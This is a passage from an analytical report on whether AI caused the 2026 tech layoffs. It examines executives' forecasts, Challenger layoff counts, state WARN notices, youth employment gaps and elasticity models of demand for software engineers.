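| Dorsey, Block | February 2026 | Most companies will do as Block did within a year | February 2027 |
| Prince, Cloudflare | May 2026 | Cuts like Cloudflare's will probably become the norm over the next year | May 2027 |

It is too early to call any of these forecasts wrong. Amodei's is the hardest to prove wrong, because he said only that it "could" happen and the later end of his range is more than three years away. Suleyman's is the boldest and will be the easiest to judge.

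Suleyman's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, but people often repeat it as a forecast about jobs. Fortune's article on Block, for example, describes him as warning that office workers have a year to 18 months before widespread displacement. The first forecast could easily come true without the second. AI might be able to do most office work by the summer of 2027 while companies take several more years to reorganize, or while laws and cautious customers keep people in their jobs. Microsoft, Suleyman's own employer, hasn't treated the two as the same. Its head of personnel denied this summer that it was simply replacing workers with AI.

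Amodei and Altman had both softened their warnings by the time Hassabis spoke to WIRED in May 2026, though Altman was never wholly on the alarmed side. A milder tone is weak evidence that someone has changed his mind. To really revise his forecast, Amodei would have to give a smaller share of jobs or a later date.

### Whether the forecasters are raising money

Hassabis suggested that people who predict mass job losses with certainty may be trying to raise money. AI developers do have that motive. If companies will buy AI to replace staff, and not only as a tool for them, developers can hope for a share of what the world spends on wages, which is far more than it spends on software. An investor who believes that AI will take half of all junior office jobs should therefore expect enormous sales and pay more for the developers' shares.

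To support the charge, a critic would need to show more than a motive. Internal messages showing that the forecasters privately expected much smaller job losses would be close to proof. A gap between what a company tells journalists and what it tells investors in share sale documents would also be good evidence, because the law punishes companies for misleading investors. Evidence that the warnings grew stronger before each round of fundraising, and that people with no financial stake expected far smaller losses, would also help.

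The evidence so far on the last two points is not very favorable to Hassabis. Amodei and Altman softened their warnings before their share sales, the opposite of what his theory predicts. Suleyman works for Microsoft, which can pay for its AI out of large profits, so he may not need to raise money. He could still have a commercial reason to exaggerate, because Microsoft sells AI. But Fortune reports that Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang agreed with Suleyman's warning, and neither runs an AI company.

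If the charge is true, and Amodei would have made his forecast whatever he believed, then his making it is no evidence about jobs. The forecast is still as likely to be right as it was before he spoke. People who dismiss a prediction because the forecaster profits from it often treat the motive as evidence for the opposite view.

Dorsey and Prince risked more than the credibility a forecaster loses by being wrong, because a chief executive who dismisses people he needs has to run the company without them. Cloudflare's layoffs were also expensive. In its second-quarter earnings call, Cloudflare (2026) raised its estimate of severance and restructuring costs for the year to as much as $165 million. If Prince had only wanted to impress investors with claims about AI, he could have done so for much less.

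## Did AI take over the work of the people who were dismissed?

By the time Meta laid off 8,000 people in May 2026, coding agents could do a growing part of an engineer's work. But neither Meta nor Amazon has published evidence that AI was doing the work of the people it dismissed. The clearest sign of AI in the wider job figures is a shortage of jobs for young people in the occupations it affects most, and even that could have other causes.

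### A test of cause

For AI to have caused a layoff by taking over the work, three things have to be true:

1. The AI could do enough of the tasks for a smaller staff to produce what the company wanted.
2. The company was using it for those tasks, or began to soon after the layoff.
3. The company would otherwise have kept the posts.

This tests only whether AI took over the work of the people who were dismissed. A layoff that helps pay for data centers can meet the third condition without meeting the other two.

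AI can also meet the first two conditions without anyone losing a job. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas told Human Resources Director about a large company where AI answers employees' questions about the staff handbook and their benefits, and the personnel staff who used to answer them now have longer conversations with people about their careers. A company that hired 1,000 people too many could install an excellent AI tool and still not meet the third condition, because it would have cut those jobs anyway.

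The evidence is best for the first condition, because outsiders can test what a tool does. It is weaker for the second, because usually only the company knows how it uses the tool, and worst for the third, because nobody can observe which staff the company would have kept if AI did not exist.

### What AI could do

The largest numbers come from the companies that build AI tools. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. A company that misleads investors in such a filing risks a lawsuit, so these figures deserve more trust than a remark in an interview.

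Still, these figures don't show how many engineers Anthropic could do without. Engineers also decide what to build, check it and find out why it broke, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. If output per engineer has risen 45-fold, the average engineer would still write more code by hand than in 2024 even with Claude writing 90% of it. Claude's share would have to reach about 98% to bring that amount back to its 2024 level.

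OpenAI's figures are more useful here because they describe finished tasks. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, compared with 23% in March. The rate also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models.

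A tool that fails at more than half of its tasks can still reduce the number of staff a company needs. Suppose a team has ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, or 30 hours in all. The team gives every task to an agent, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failed tasks by hand. At March's success rate, the team needs about 28 hours, a saving of 6%. At October's rate, it needs about 21 hours, a saving of 29%. On those assumptions, the agents would have saved a team of ten less than one person's time in March, but by October about seven people could do the work of ten.

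Meta's layoffs fell between those two dates, and Amazon's two largest rounds came before both. My assumption of half an hour of checking per task is weak only because harder work takes longer to check. At an hour per task, the March saving would disappear.

Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate across all of their work is probably lower.

The agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. Meta's median employee earned $388,200 in 2025. OpenAI pays far less than list price for its own models, and most employees elsewhere use far less AI. But a company that paid list price for this much AI would save money only if each engineer became much more productive.

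Independent trials have found much smaller effects, although they tested older tools. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reported that they took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR began a second trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

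METR thought the second trial probably understated the benefit, because some programmers had begun to hold back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which itself suggests that they found it useful. But a time saving of 18% is far short of the "three or four times" in Hassabis's hypothetical, though most of the trial took place before or around the change in the tools that Prince and Dorsey noticed in late 2025.

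### Why AI laboratories are a poor guide

Anthropic and OpenAI have advantages over an ordinary employer. Their staff know the models unusually well, can use them before customers do, and don't pay the retail price. Much of their work is also easy to check by running it. A programmer at Amazon, by contrast, may be changing a payment system that thousands of other programs depend on, and a plausible mistake there could be very costly.

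The laboratories also have more research to do than their staff can complete, so they mostly use the time an agent saves to do more research. Their figures are good evidence of what the tools can do in favorable conditions, but not of how many people another company can dismiss.

Meta and Amazon are closer to those conditions than most employers, since both build AI models and employ many software engineers. Meta might be able to do what the laboratories could do in October 2026 a few months after them. But both companies also laid off people who weren't engineers, and AI's success at research and coding doesn't show that it could replace a recruiter or a manager of outside sellers.

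### Whether the companies were using it

Meta's internal plan is evidence of what its managers expected from AI, not evidence that the company was already using it that way. In the spring of 2026, Meta was still recording keystrokes to train its agents.

Amazon's staff used AI, but it is hard to tell how much of that use was productive. Human Resources Director reports that Amazon workers began gaming an internal leaderboard of AI use. If a company ranks people by how much they use a tool, they will use it a lot whether or not it helps. The same doubt applies to any employer that cites rising use as proof that AI is doing the work, including Cloudflare, which cited a 600% increase.

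The software company Oracle cut 21,000 jobs in 2026. One of the employees who lost their jobs learned by email that increased investment in AI was the reason. She told The Irish Times that Oracle had pressed staff to use AI and that "they were using us to train something that [would] ultimately replace us". The paper gave her the pseudonym Lindsay because she is in a legal dispute with Oracle.

Her account is evidence that Oracle wanted AI to do such work, but it doesn't show whether AI was doing hers when she left. The reason in the email was investment, which could apply even if AI hadn't learned her job.

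### How Challenger counts layoffs

Most news reports about the number of jobs lost to AI rely on figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Every month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It first recorded AI as a reason in 2023, according to its *Challenger Report* (2025).

The latest figures, from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), show that employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and gave AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28%. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about 21% of the total. The table compares these figures with earlier periods. The total for 2025 comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), and the August to October row is what remains after subtracting the other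 months.

| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| January to July 2026 | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August to October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI rose more than fourfold between 2025 and 2026, partly because cuts attributed to other causes fell. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and most of the drop came from government, retail and warehousing, according to the breakdown by Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. The share would therefore have risen even if the number of AI-attributed layoffs had stayed the same, but that number also rose, to about two and a half times its 2025 level.

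The monthly figures vary far too much to track what AI can do. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October and almost 17 times as many in November. The totals depend on when a few large employers announce cuts.

In November, Procter & Gamble, the consumer products company based in Cincinnati, Ohio, said that by 2030 it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply, partly because of AI. That month, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, up from 1,380. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both increases. If Challenger attributed the company's plan to AI, most of November's AI-attributed layoffs are jobs that one company intends to remove over the next four years.

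Insurers also announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, including the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. Allstate cited AI as a factor in its cuts. Andy Challenger said these employers were tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done", which again describes something they expect.

### What the count leaves out

Challenger records the reasons employers give for layoffs and doesn't check them, so its count can't separate replacement from AI washing. Its AI category also doesn't separate jobs replaced by AI from jobs cut to pay for it. Fortune (2024) reported that in the category's early months, it included both jobs whose tasks the technology had replaced and jobs that companies cut to free up money for hiring people with AI skills. Meta's layoffs would fit the category even if AI couldn't do any of the tasks of the people who left.

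The count also seems to list each job cut under one reason, since the November figures for AI and for economic conditions add up without overlap. If a company had over-hired, lost customers and also adopted AI, its cuts would be listed under whichever reason Challenger picks.

Employers can also understate AI's role in layoffs. Andrew Challenger told Fortune in 2024 that his firm was "certainly undercounting" layoffs caused by AI, because companies that mentioned it got weeks of headlines and others had learned not to. Employers have mentioned AI much more often since then, but his point still applies to any that would rather not discuss it.

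Even if the attributions are accurate, the layoffs attributed to AI in 2026 amount to fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that she was "not seeing" mass replacement in the labor data. The November jobs report covers only one month, so it is weak evidence either way about AI's effect. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

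### Official layoff notices

American employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, and several states have their own versions. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file a notice whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick the box then name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

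In the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among them, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). This is consistent with Jassy's statement that Amazon's October 2025 cuts were not AI-driven. The first year ended before Meta's May layoffs, so these notices do not cover them.

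AI probably contributed to some of the layoffs at the 160 companies, since employers across the country were attributing tens of thousands of cuts to it. Some companies may have told investors one thing and the state another, but an honest employer might also leave the box empty because the question is unclear. A company could reasonably say that automation played no part if it cut jobs to pay for AI, or if it only hopes AI will do the work later. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), said that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts.

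Other states are now asking employers similar questions. Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026. California's governor signed a law in September that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The state will publish a summary of these disclosures every quarter. The law takes effect in July 2027. It leaves the existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Meta is based in California, so any large layoff there after July 2027 should produce a more direct answer than its memos did. Giella also describes a bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, that would require employers, including federal agencies, to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

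### Job titles at Amazon

Washington State's layoff notices list the jobs that Amazon cut. If AI were replacing particular kinds of work, the cuts should be concentrated in the jobs it does best.

There is some sign that it did. Nearly 2,200 of Amazon's job cuts were in Washington, and more than half of those were in core product and engineering roles, according to the headline of an earlier GeekWire report that accompanies Schlosser's article. But Amazon employs many engineers around Seattle, so cutting the same share of every department would also fall heavily on them. To tell whether engineers were cut disproportionately, we would need to know what share of the company's local office staff are engineers.

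The August notice looks less like automation. In Bellevue, Amazon dismissed junior engineers, applied scientists, senior software managers and a legal vice president. No single AI tool does all of those jobs. The mixture suggests that Amazon was closing or shrinking whole teams, as its managers said, although AI could still have influenced which teams they thought they could spare.

### What executives report

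In August 2026, Futurism reported that more than 90% of surveyed executives had seen no effect of AI on employment at their companies. In *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, Tangermann (2026) treated this as evidence that layoffs were continuing even though AI had not brought the expected benefits. The survey is good, but its answers were at least seven months old by then.

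Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of the executives, who took part without pay. The executives chose one of five answers to describe how AI had affected the number of people at their own firm over the past three years, from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%, with "no impact" in the middle.

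This question directly addresses the third condition, because executives had to compare their staffing with what it would have been without AI. The share who answered "no impact" was 95% in Germany, 89% in both the United States and Britain, and 81% in Australia. The researchers estimated that AI had lowered employment by 0.09% at the American firms and 0.14% at the British ones, and had raised it slightly at the German and Australian ones.

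This is strong evidence that AI had not replaced large numbers of people by the end of 2025, but weaker evidence about the layoffs of 2026. Prince and Dorsey both said the tools changed in the last weeks of 2025, when the survey was already under way, and few companies could have reorganized by January. The result also describes firms in general, so even if nine firms in ten see no effect, the tenth may be a very large one.

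The executives expected AI to have more effect on jobs over the next three years. On average they forecast a 0.7% fall in employment at their firms, and 26% thought AI would reduce it. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that a fall of that size would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American executives forecast a fall of 1.2%. British executives forecast 1.4%, up from 0.8% in early 2025. Executives at larger firms tended to expect bigger cuts.

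The panel members have forecast their own firms' sales and staffing quite accurately a year ahead, which gives some reason to take their views on AI seriously. But they had no such record with AI, and they used it themselves for only about an hour and a half a week. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5%.

### Young people in exposed occupations

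Employment records don't depend on what employers are willing to say. Economists who use them usually score each occupation by how many of its tasks AI can do or speed up, and call the high-scoring ones exposed. They then compare employment in exposed occupations with employment in the rest, before and after AI tools became common. A recession that hurts both groups equally doesn't affect this comparison.

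Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University have produced the best-known estimates. In an earlier paper, they used records from the payroll company ADP to estimate that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16%, according to a summary by Yotzov and colleagues. The estimate accounted for shocks to individual firms, so one employer's bad year should not be mistaken for an effect of AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), published in August, they estimated that employment of this age group in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

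The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean employers dismissed a fifth of young programmers. The gap would also appear if employment grew in both groups but more slowly in the exposed one. The three economists did not find that AI was pushing people out of work across the economy.

Pandemic hiring could also have opened the gap, because technology companies hired far too many programmers, and programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI. Controlling for how well each firm was doing overall only partly corrects for this if the firm had hired too many programmers in particular. If AI became good enough to replace much of this work only in late 2025, it can't have done so earlier, when the gap was already 16%. But some employers may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

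The Banque de France reached a similar result in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but the bank found no discernible fall in total headcount. Employers may have kept their older staff and taken on fewer beginners, or hired some beginners on temporary contracts.

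Statistics Canada was more doubtful, finding no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must have caused at least part of the decline. This doesn't rule out a smaller effect from AI.

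Yotzov and colleagues cite two earlier studies whose results also differ. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or employment in Denmark as of 2024. Teutloff and colleagues found that ChatGPT had reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for freelance machine-learning programming by 24%. Freelancers may feel the effect sooner because a customer can stop ordering translations without dismissing anyone.

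### Fewer hires without layoffs

An employer can shrink a department in much the same way. Suppose a company has 1,000 junior staff, and a quarter of them leave or are promoted every year. It normally hires 250 people to replace them. If AI makes the rest more productive and the company hires only 150 a year, it will have 900 junior staff after one year and 825 after two. It will have removed 175 jobs without laying anyone off, so none of them will appear in Challenger's count.

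Young people notice a drop in hiring first, while older employees who stay in their jobs may see no change. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in an office job started it recently, and they will all leave the age group within four years, so only new hiring can keep their numbers up.

Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected AI to reduce their staff how they would do it. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. In 2026, Meta both dismissed employees and closed 6,000 vacancies. Most of the people who would have filled those vacancies will never know it.

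## When engineers produce more, does a company need fewer of them?

If AI lets each engineer produce three times as much, a company can maintain its current output with a third of its engineers. How many it will want depends on how much more it can sell or use once each piece of work costs less. For decades, demand for software grew fast enough to add developer jobs even as each developer got more done. Coding jobs in the United States were still increasing in early 2026, but much more slowly than before 2022. By November, technology companies were advertising barely more engineering jobs than a year earlier.

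### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If a 1% price cut leads customers to buy 2% more, the elasticity is 2. Economists call demand elastic when the figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1. At exactly 1, the extra sales make up for the lower price, so customers spend the same total.

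Demand for food is inelastic. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* that people eat a fairly fixed number of calories, so farms needed far fewer workers when machines took over the work. The amount of software, by contrast, has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code.

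The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises the total amount used. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865. Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheaper, and people found more uses for it, as *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, recounts. Total coal use rises only if demand for power grows by more than the engines improve. If a new engine needs half the coal for the same work, people have to want more than twice as much power.

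When people apply the Jevons paradox to the layoffs, engineers take the place of coal. People often cite the paradox to mean only that cheaper software will lead to more software, which is very likely. But for companies to need more engineers, the amount of software has to grow faster than each engineer's output. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), which applies the paradox to software made with AI agents, treats whether this will happen as an empirical question that productivity gains alone can't settle.

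### The simplest case

In a simple model, a company's only cost is its engineers' wages, and it passes every saving on to its customers. AI multiplies each engineer's output by A.

1. Each unit of software now takes 1/A as much labor, so its cost and its price fall to 1/A of what they were.
2. If the elasticity is e at every price, customers buy A^e times as much.
3. Each engineer makes A times as much, so the company needs A^e ÷ A, or A^(e−1), times as many engineers.

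If A is 3, the company needs 42% fewer engineers with an elasticity of 0.5, the same number with an elasticity of 1, and 73% more with an elasticity of 1.5.

Hassabis's hope of doing "three or four times more stuff" with the engineers he had describes the case where e equals 1. Customers would have to buy three times as much software when the price falls by two-thirds. This doesn't require the Jevons paradox, because the amount of engineering stays the same.

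The result also depends on the company passing its savings on to customers, through either a lower price or a better product at the old price. If it keeps the savings as profit instead, it sells no more than before and needs only a third of its engineers, however elastic demand is. Competition tends to prevent this in the long run.

A company whose sales would have grown by a third anyway can also absorb a one-third rise in output per engineer without dismissing anyone or lowering prices.

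Meta and Amazon don't sell most of the software their engineers write. Meta gives its apps away and earns its money from advertising, and much of Amazon's software runs its own online store. For them, the "price" is what a project costs the company, and the elasticity depends on how many more projects managers approve when each one costs a third as much. Hassabis, who spoke of "a million ideas", evidently thought he would approve many more.

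### When wages are only part of the cost

Most companies have costs besides engineers' wages. Suppose a product costs $100 per unit to make, with $50 going to engineers' wages and $50 to everything else, such as servers and offices. If each engineer's output triples, wages per unit fall to about $17, but the other $50 doesn't change. Each unit now costs about $67, so the price falls by only a third.

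If the company cuts its price by a third and the elasticity of demand is 1, customers buy one and a half times as much. Each engineer produces three times as much, so the company needs half as many engineers. To keep them all, it would have to sell three times as much at the lower price, which requires an elasticity of about 2.7.

AI tools also cost money. If they add $10 to the cost of each unit, the price falls only to $77, and the elasticity of demand must be about 4.1 for the company to keep all its engineers. If they add $33, they cancel the saving and the price doesn't fall. The table shows how many engineers a company needs for every 100 it had before, when output per engineer triples.

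| Elasticity | Wages are the only cost | Wages are half the cost | Wages are half the cost, and AI adds $10 to a $100 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 41 | 38 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 43 |
| 1.5 | 173 | 61 | 50 |
| 2 | 300 | 75 | 57 |
| 3 | 900 | 113 | 74 |

The right-hand columns more closely describe companies whose computing bills are rising. At Meta, spending on data centers is growing much faster than the payroll, so more productive engineers reduce a shrinking share of the total cost. Even if such a company has plenty of good ideas, faster engineers may not make its products much cheaper.

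Cheaper AI may not shrink those bills. AI developers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) shows that a lower price per token raises a company's total spending if, again, the elasticity is above 1. The paper argues that this is likely, because companies respond to lower prices by building more complicated systems of agents, which use more tokens for the same task. So the Jevons paradox could hold for a company's computing even if the company needs fewer engineers.

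### One company and its industry

A company that cuts its prices before its rivals do gains some of their customers as well as people who are new to the market. Demand for one company's products is therefore usually more elastic than demand for its whole industry's products.

Suppose ten companies of equal size employ 100 engineers each, wages are their only cost, and the industry's elasticity of demand is 0.5. If output per engineer triples at all of them, the industry needs 577 engineers instead of 1,000. But if one company moved quickly and won a quarter of the market, it needs 144 engineers, 44% more than before, while the other nine need about 48 each.

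An executive who says AI makes him want more engineers can therefore be right about his own company even if the same isn't true of others. Prince's plan to hire as many highly productive engineers as he can find might work well for Cloudflare, but its competitors can't all gain customers by taking them from one another.

Large technology companies could also cut engineers while the rest of the economy hires them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more software engineers in total but don't expect big technology companies to get bigger. They note that most software engineers already work outside the software industry, and think that share might grow. If they are right, layoffs at Meta and Amazon are weak evidence of the overall demand for engineers, and strong overall demand wouldn't prove that those two companies should have kept theirs.

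### What else limits growth

Extra engineering is useful only if the rest of the company can keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it if it fails. They argue that AI has sped up the building but left most of the rest to people.

Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It found that AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code written but only 30% more releases, the versions that developers make available to users. Each release may contain more than it used to, so 30% could understate the gain. Still, 1.3 is probably a better estimate of A than 8. With A at 1.3 and wages the only cost, an elasticity of 0.5 means 12% fewer engineers and an elasticity of 1.5 means 14% more, both much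 smaller changes than with A at 8.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2019 paper in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If AI did all of that coding instantly and nothing else, output per developer would rise by a factor of 1.1 to 2.6. To reach Hassabis's "three or four times", AI would also have to take over part of the debugging, testing or planning. Coding agents already do some of this, so the older surveys of developers' time don't set a fixed limit on the gain.

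Agents also create work for the people who check their code. In SWE-chat, a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, only 44% of the code the agents produced was in the versions the developers finally saved to their projects. The developers volunteered to be recorded, so they may not be typical.

If deciding what to build has become the bottleneck, companies should want more product managers, who choose what a product does and for whom. There is some sign of this in *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which reports that open product manager jobs at technology companies have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. But actual hiring of product managers has been flat or falling, so the shift is modest.

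Sales can also be the limit. Salesforce's choice to add salespeople but not engineers makes sense if it could already build more than it could sell. Management can be the limit too, as Meta found with its very large teams.

All of this weakens Hassabis's advice in the short run, since a company can't put spare engineers to work on projects that nobody has chosen or has time to test. But some engineers can learn to choose and test projects, so an employer that lacks people to do this work has a reason to try retraining them before dismissing them.

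### Textiles, steel and cars

As workers have produced more, employment has sometimes grown and sometimes fallen, even within the same industry. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied American textiles, steel and cars using data covering two centuries. In all three, machines greatly reduced the labor needed for each unit of output, yet employment grew for many decades before it fell.

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, attributes this to a change in the elasticity of demand. In the early nineteenth century, cloth was expensive and most people owned little of it. As machines made it cheaper, people bought so much more that the mills needed more workers, even though each yard took far less labor. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had plenty of clothes, and cloth was already used for many other things. Further price cuts no longer increased sales much, so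 new machines reduced the number of jobs.

In the formula, e fell from above 1 to below 1, and the same kind of productivity gain that had once created jobs began to destroy them. This is a good reason to distrust claims that automation always creates work or always eliminates it. It also means that no one can predict from an industry's long record of growth when that growth will end.

The answer therefore depends on whether software today is more like cloth in 1850 or cloth in 1950. Narayanan and Kapoor think that demand for code is still far from its limit, if it has one. They point to people who now use AI to make small, single-purpose programs that would not have been worth writing before. This is good evidence of unmet demand for software, but weaker evidence of demand for engineers, because many of those people write the programs without an engineer.

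### Developers' jobs since 2022

The number of American software developers has kept growing so far. *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the number reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Output per developer rose by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total software output rose faster, by about 9.3% a year, so companies needed more developers.

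If lower prices had caused all of that growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.5, because output grew about 1.5 times as fast as output per developer. The true figure is probably lower, since customers would have bought more software anyway as the economy grew. The numbers are also rough, because growth of 9.3% in output and 6.0% in productivity implies about 3% more developers a year, while an increase of 400,000 since late 2022 is more than 5% a year.

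Output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025 and the number of developers still grew, so Bessen finds it hard to see why a further 50% improvement in productivity would eliminate jobs. But those gains took 22 years. Customers need time to think of new uses for cheap software, and companies need time to build it. If productivity rises by 50% in two years, employers may cut jobs long before demand catches up.

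Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board found a less encouraging trend in a broader group of workers. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) covers all occupations in which programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of American jobs. Employment in these occupations grew by nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT and by only about 1% a year afterwards.

Some of that slowdown could reflect trouble in the industries where coders work, such as the slump after the pandemic boom. To allow for this, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would have been if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same. Actual employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly than this estimate, a difference of roughly 500,000 jobs over three years.

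Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many people who would have become coders presumably found other work, and some may be using their programming skills in occupations the study doesn't count. A tax change that took effect in 2022 also made software development more expensive for American companies. And when they made their definition of a coder about a quarter wider or narrower, roughly half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The slowdown looks real, but its size and cause are uncertain.

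Bank tellers, an occupation on which Crane and Soto tested their method, show why a stable number of jobs can be misleading. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, yet the number of tellers stayed about level from 1980. Economists have attributed this partly to banks opening more branches as branches became cheaper. But if tellers had kept their share of banks' staff, their number would have grown dramatically. Comparing tellers with other bank employees therefore reveals a lot of harm from the machines that counting tellers alone would miss.

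The Federal Reserve study is some evidence against the idea that the Jevons paradox already applies to engineers. If the elasticity were 1.5 and nothing else had changed, the faster productivity growth after 2022 should have raised the growth in developers' jobs from about 2% a year to 3%. Crane and Soto found a sharp slowdown instead, though in a broader group of jobs. They suggest that employers who expect AI to replace labor soon may stop hiring before it has made anyone more productive. They also think elastic demand is more likely in the long run than in the short run, because businesses take time to develop new products. On that view, jobs could shrink first and grow later.

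### Vacancies in 2025 and 2026

Vacancies usually change sooner than total employment, and they have been more volatile. Software developer listings on the job site Indeed more than doubled during the hiring boom that peaked in 2022. By February 2025 they were about 35% lower than five years earlier, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025).

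Software postings then began to recover. Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab, found in mid-2026 that American software postings had risen almost 15% since late February 2025, when Anthropic introduced its coding agent Claude Code, while total postings had fallen 7%. This fits the idea that coding agents made engineers more valuable, though a recovery was also likely after such a steep fall. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

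Whether demand appears to have risen or fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI depends heavily on the starting date. In May 2026, Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, told a conference that demand was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI (Fortune, 2026). That was true of the previous year. But between May 2022 and May 2026, job postings generally fell most in the most exposed occupations, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and the decline began before ChatGPT existed.

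The recovery also favored some engineers over others. Senior jobs accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%, with some jobs in both groups. Employers wanted experienced people who could work with AI, which is consistent with the shortage of jobs for younger workers in occupations exposed to AI.

More recent figures suggest that the recovery has stalled, at least at technology companies. Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter for people who build technology products, used a database of openings at more than 9,000 of these companies worldwide. Open engineering jobs grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer of them than in March. If cheaper engineering were greatly increasing demand for it, one would expect to see more growth at these companies over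 the past year.

Hiring looks weaker than job advertising. A second database that Rachitsky used shows American companies hiring about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the number in 2022. The database must miss some hiring, because Bessen's figures imply that the number of developers grew by more than that in an average year, and employers also had to replace those who left. But the decline is probably real, since the count has fallen every year since 2022. Rachitsky thinks companies are finding it harder to get great engineers. They may also be pickier, or slower to fill the jobs they advertise.

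### Other office work

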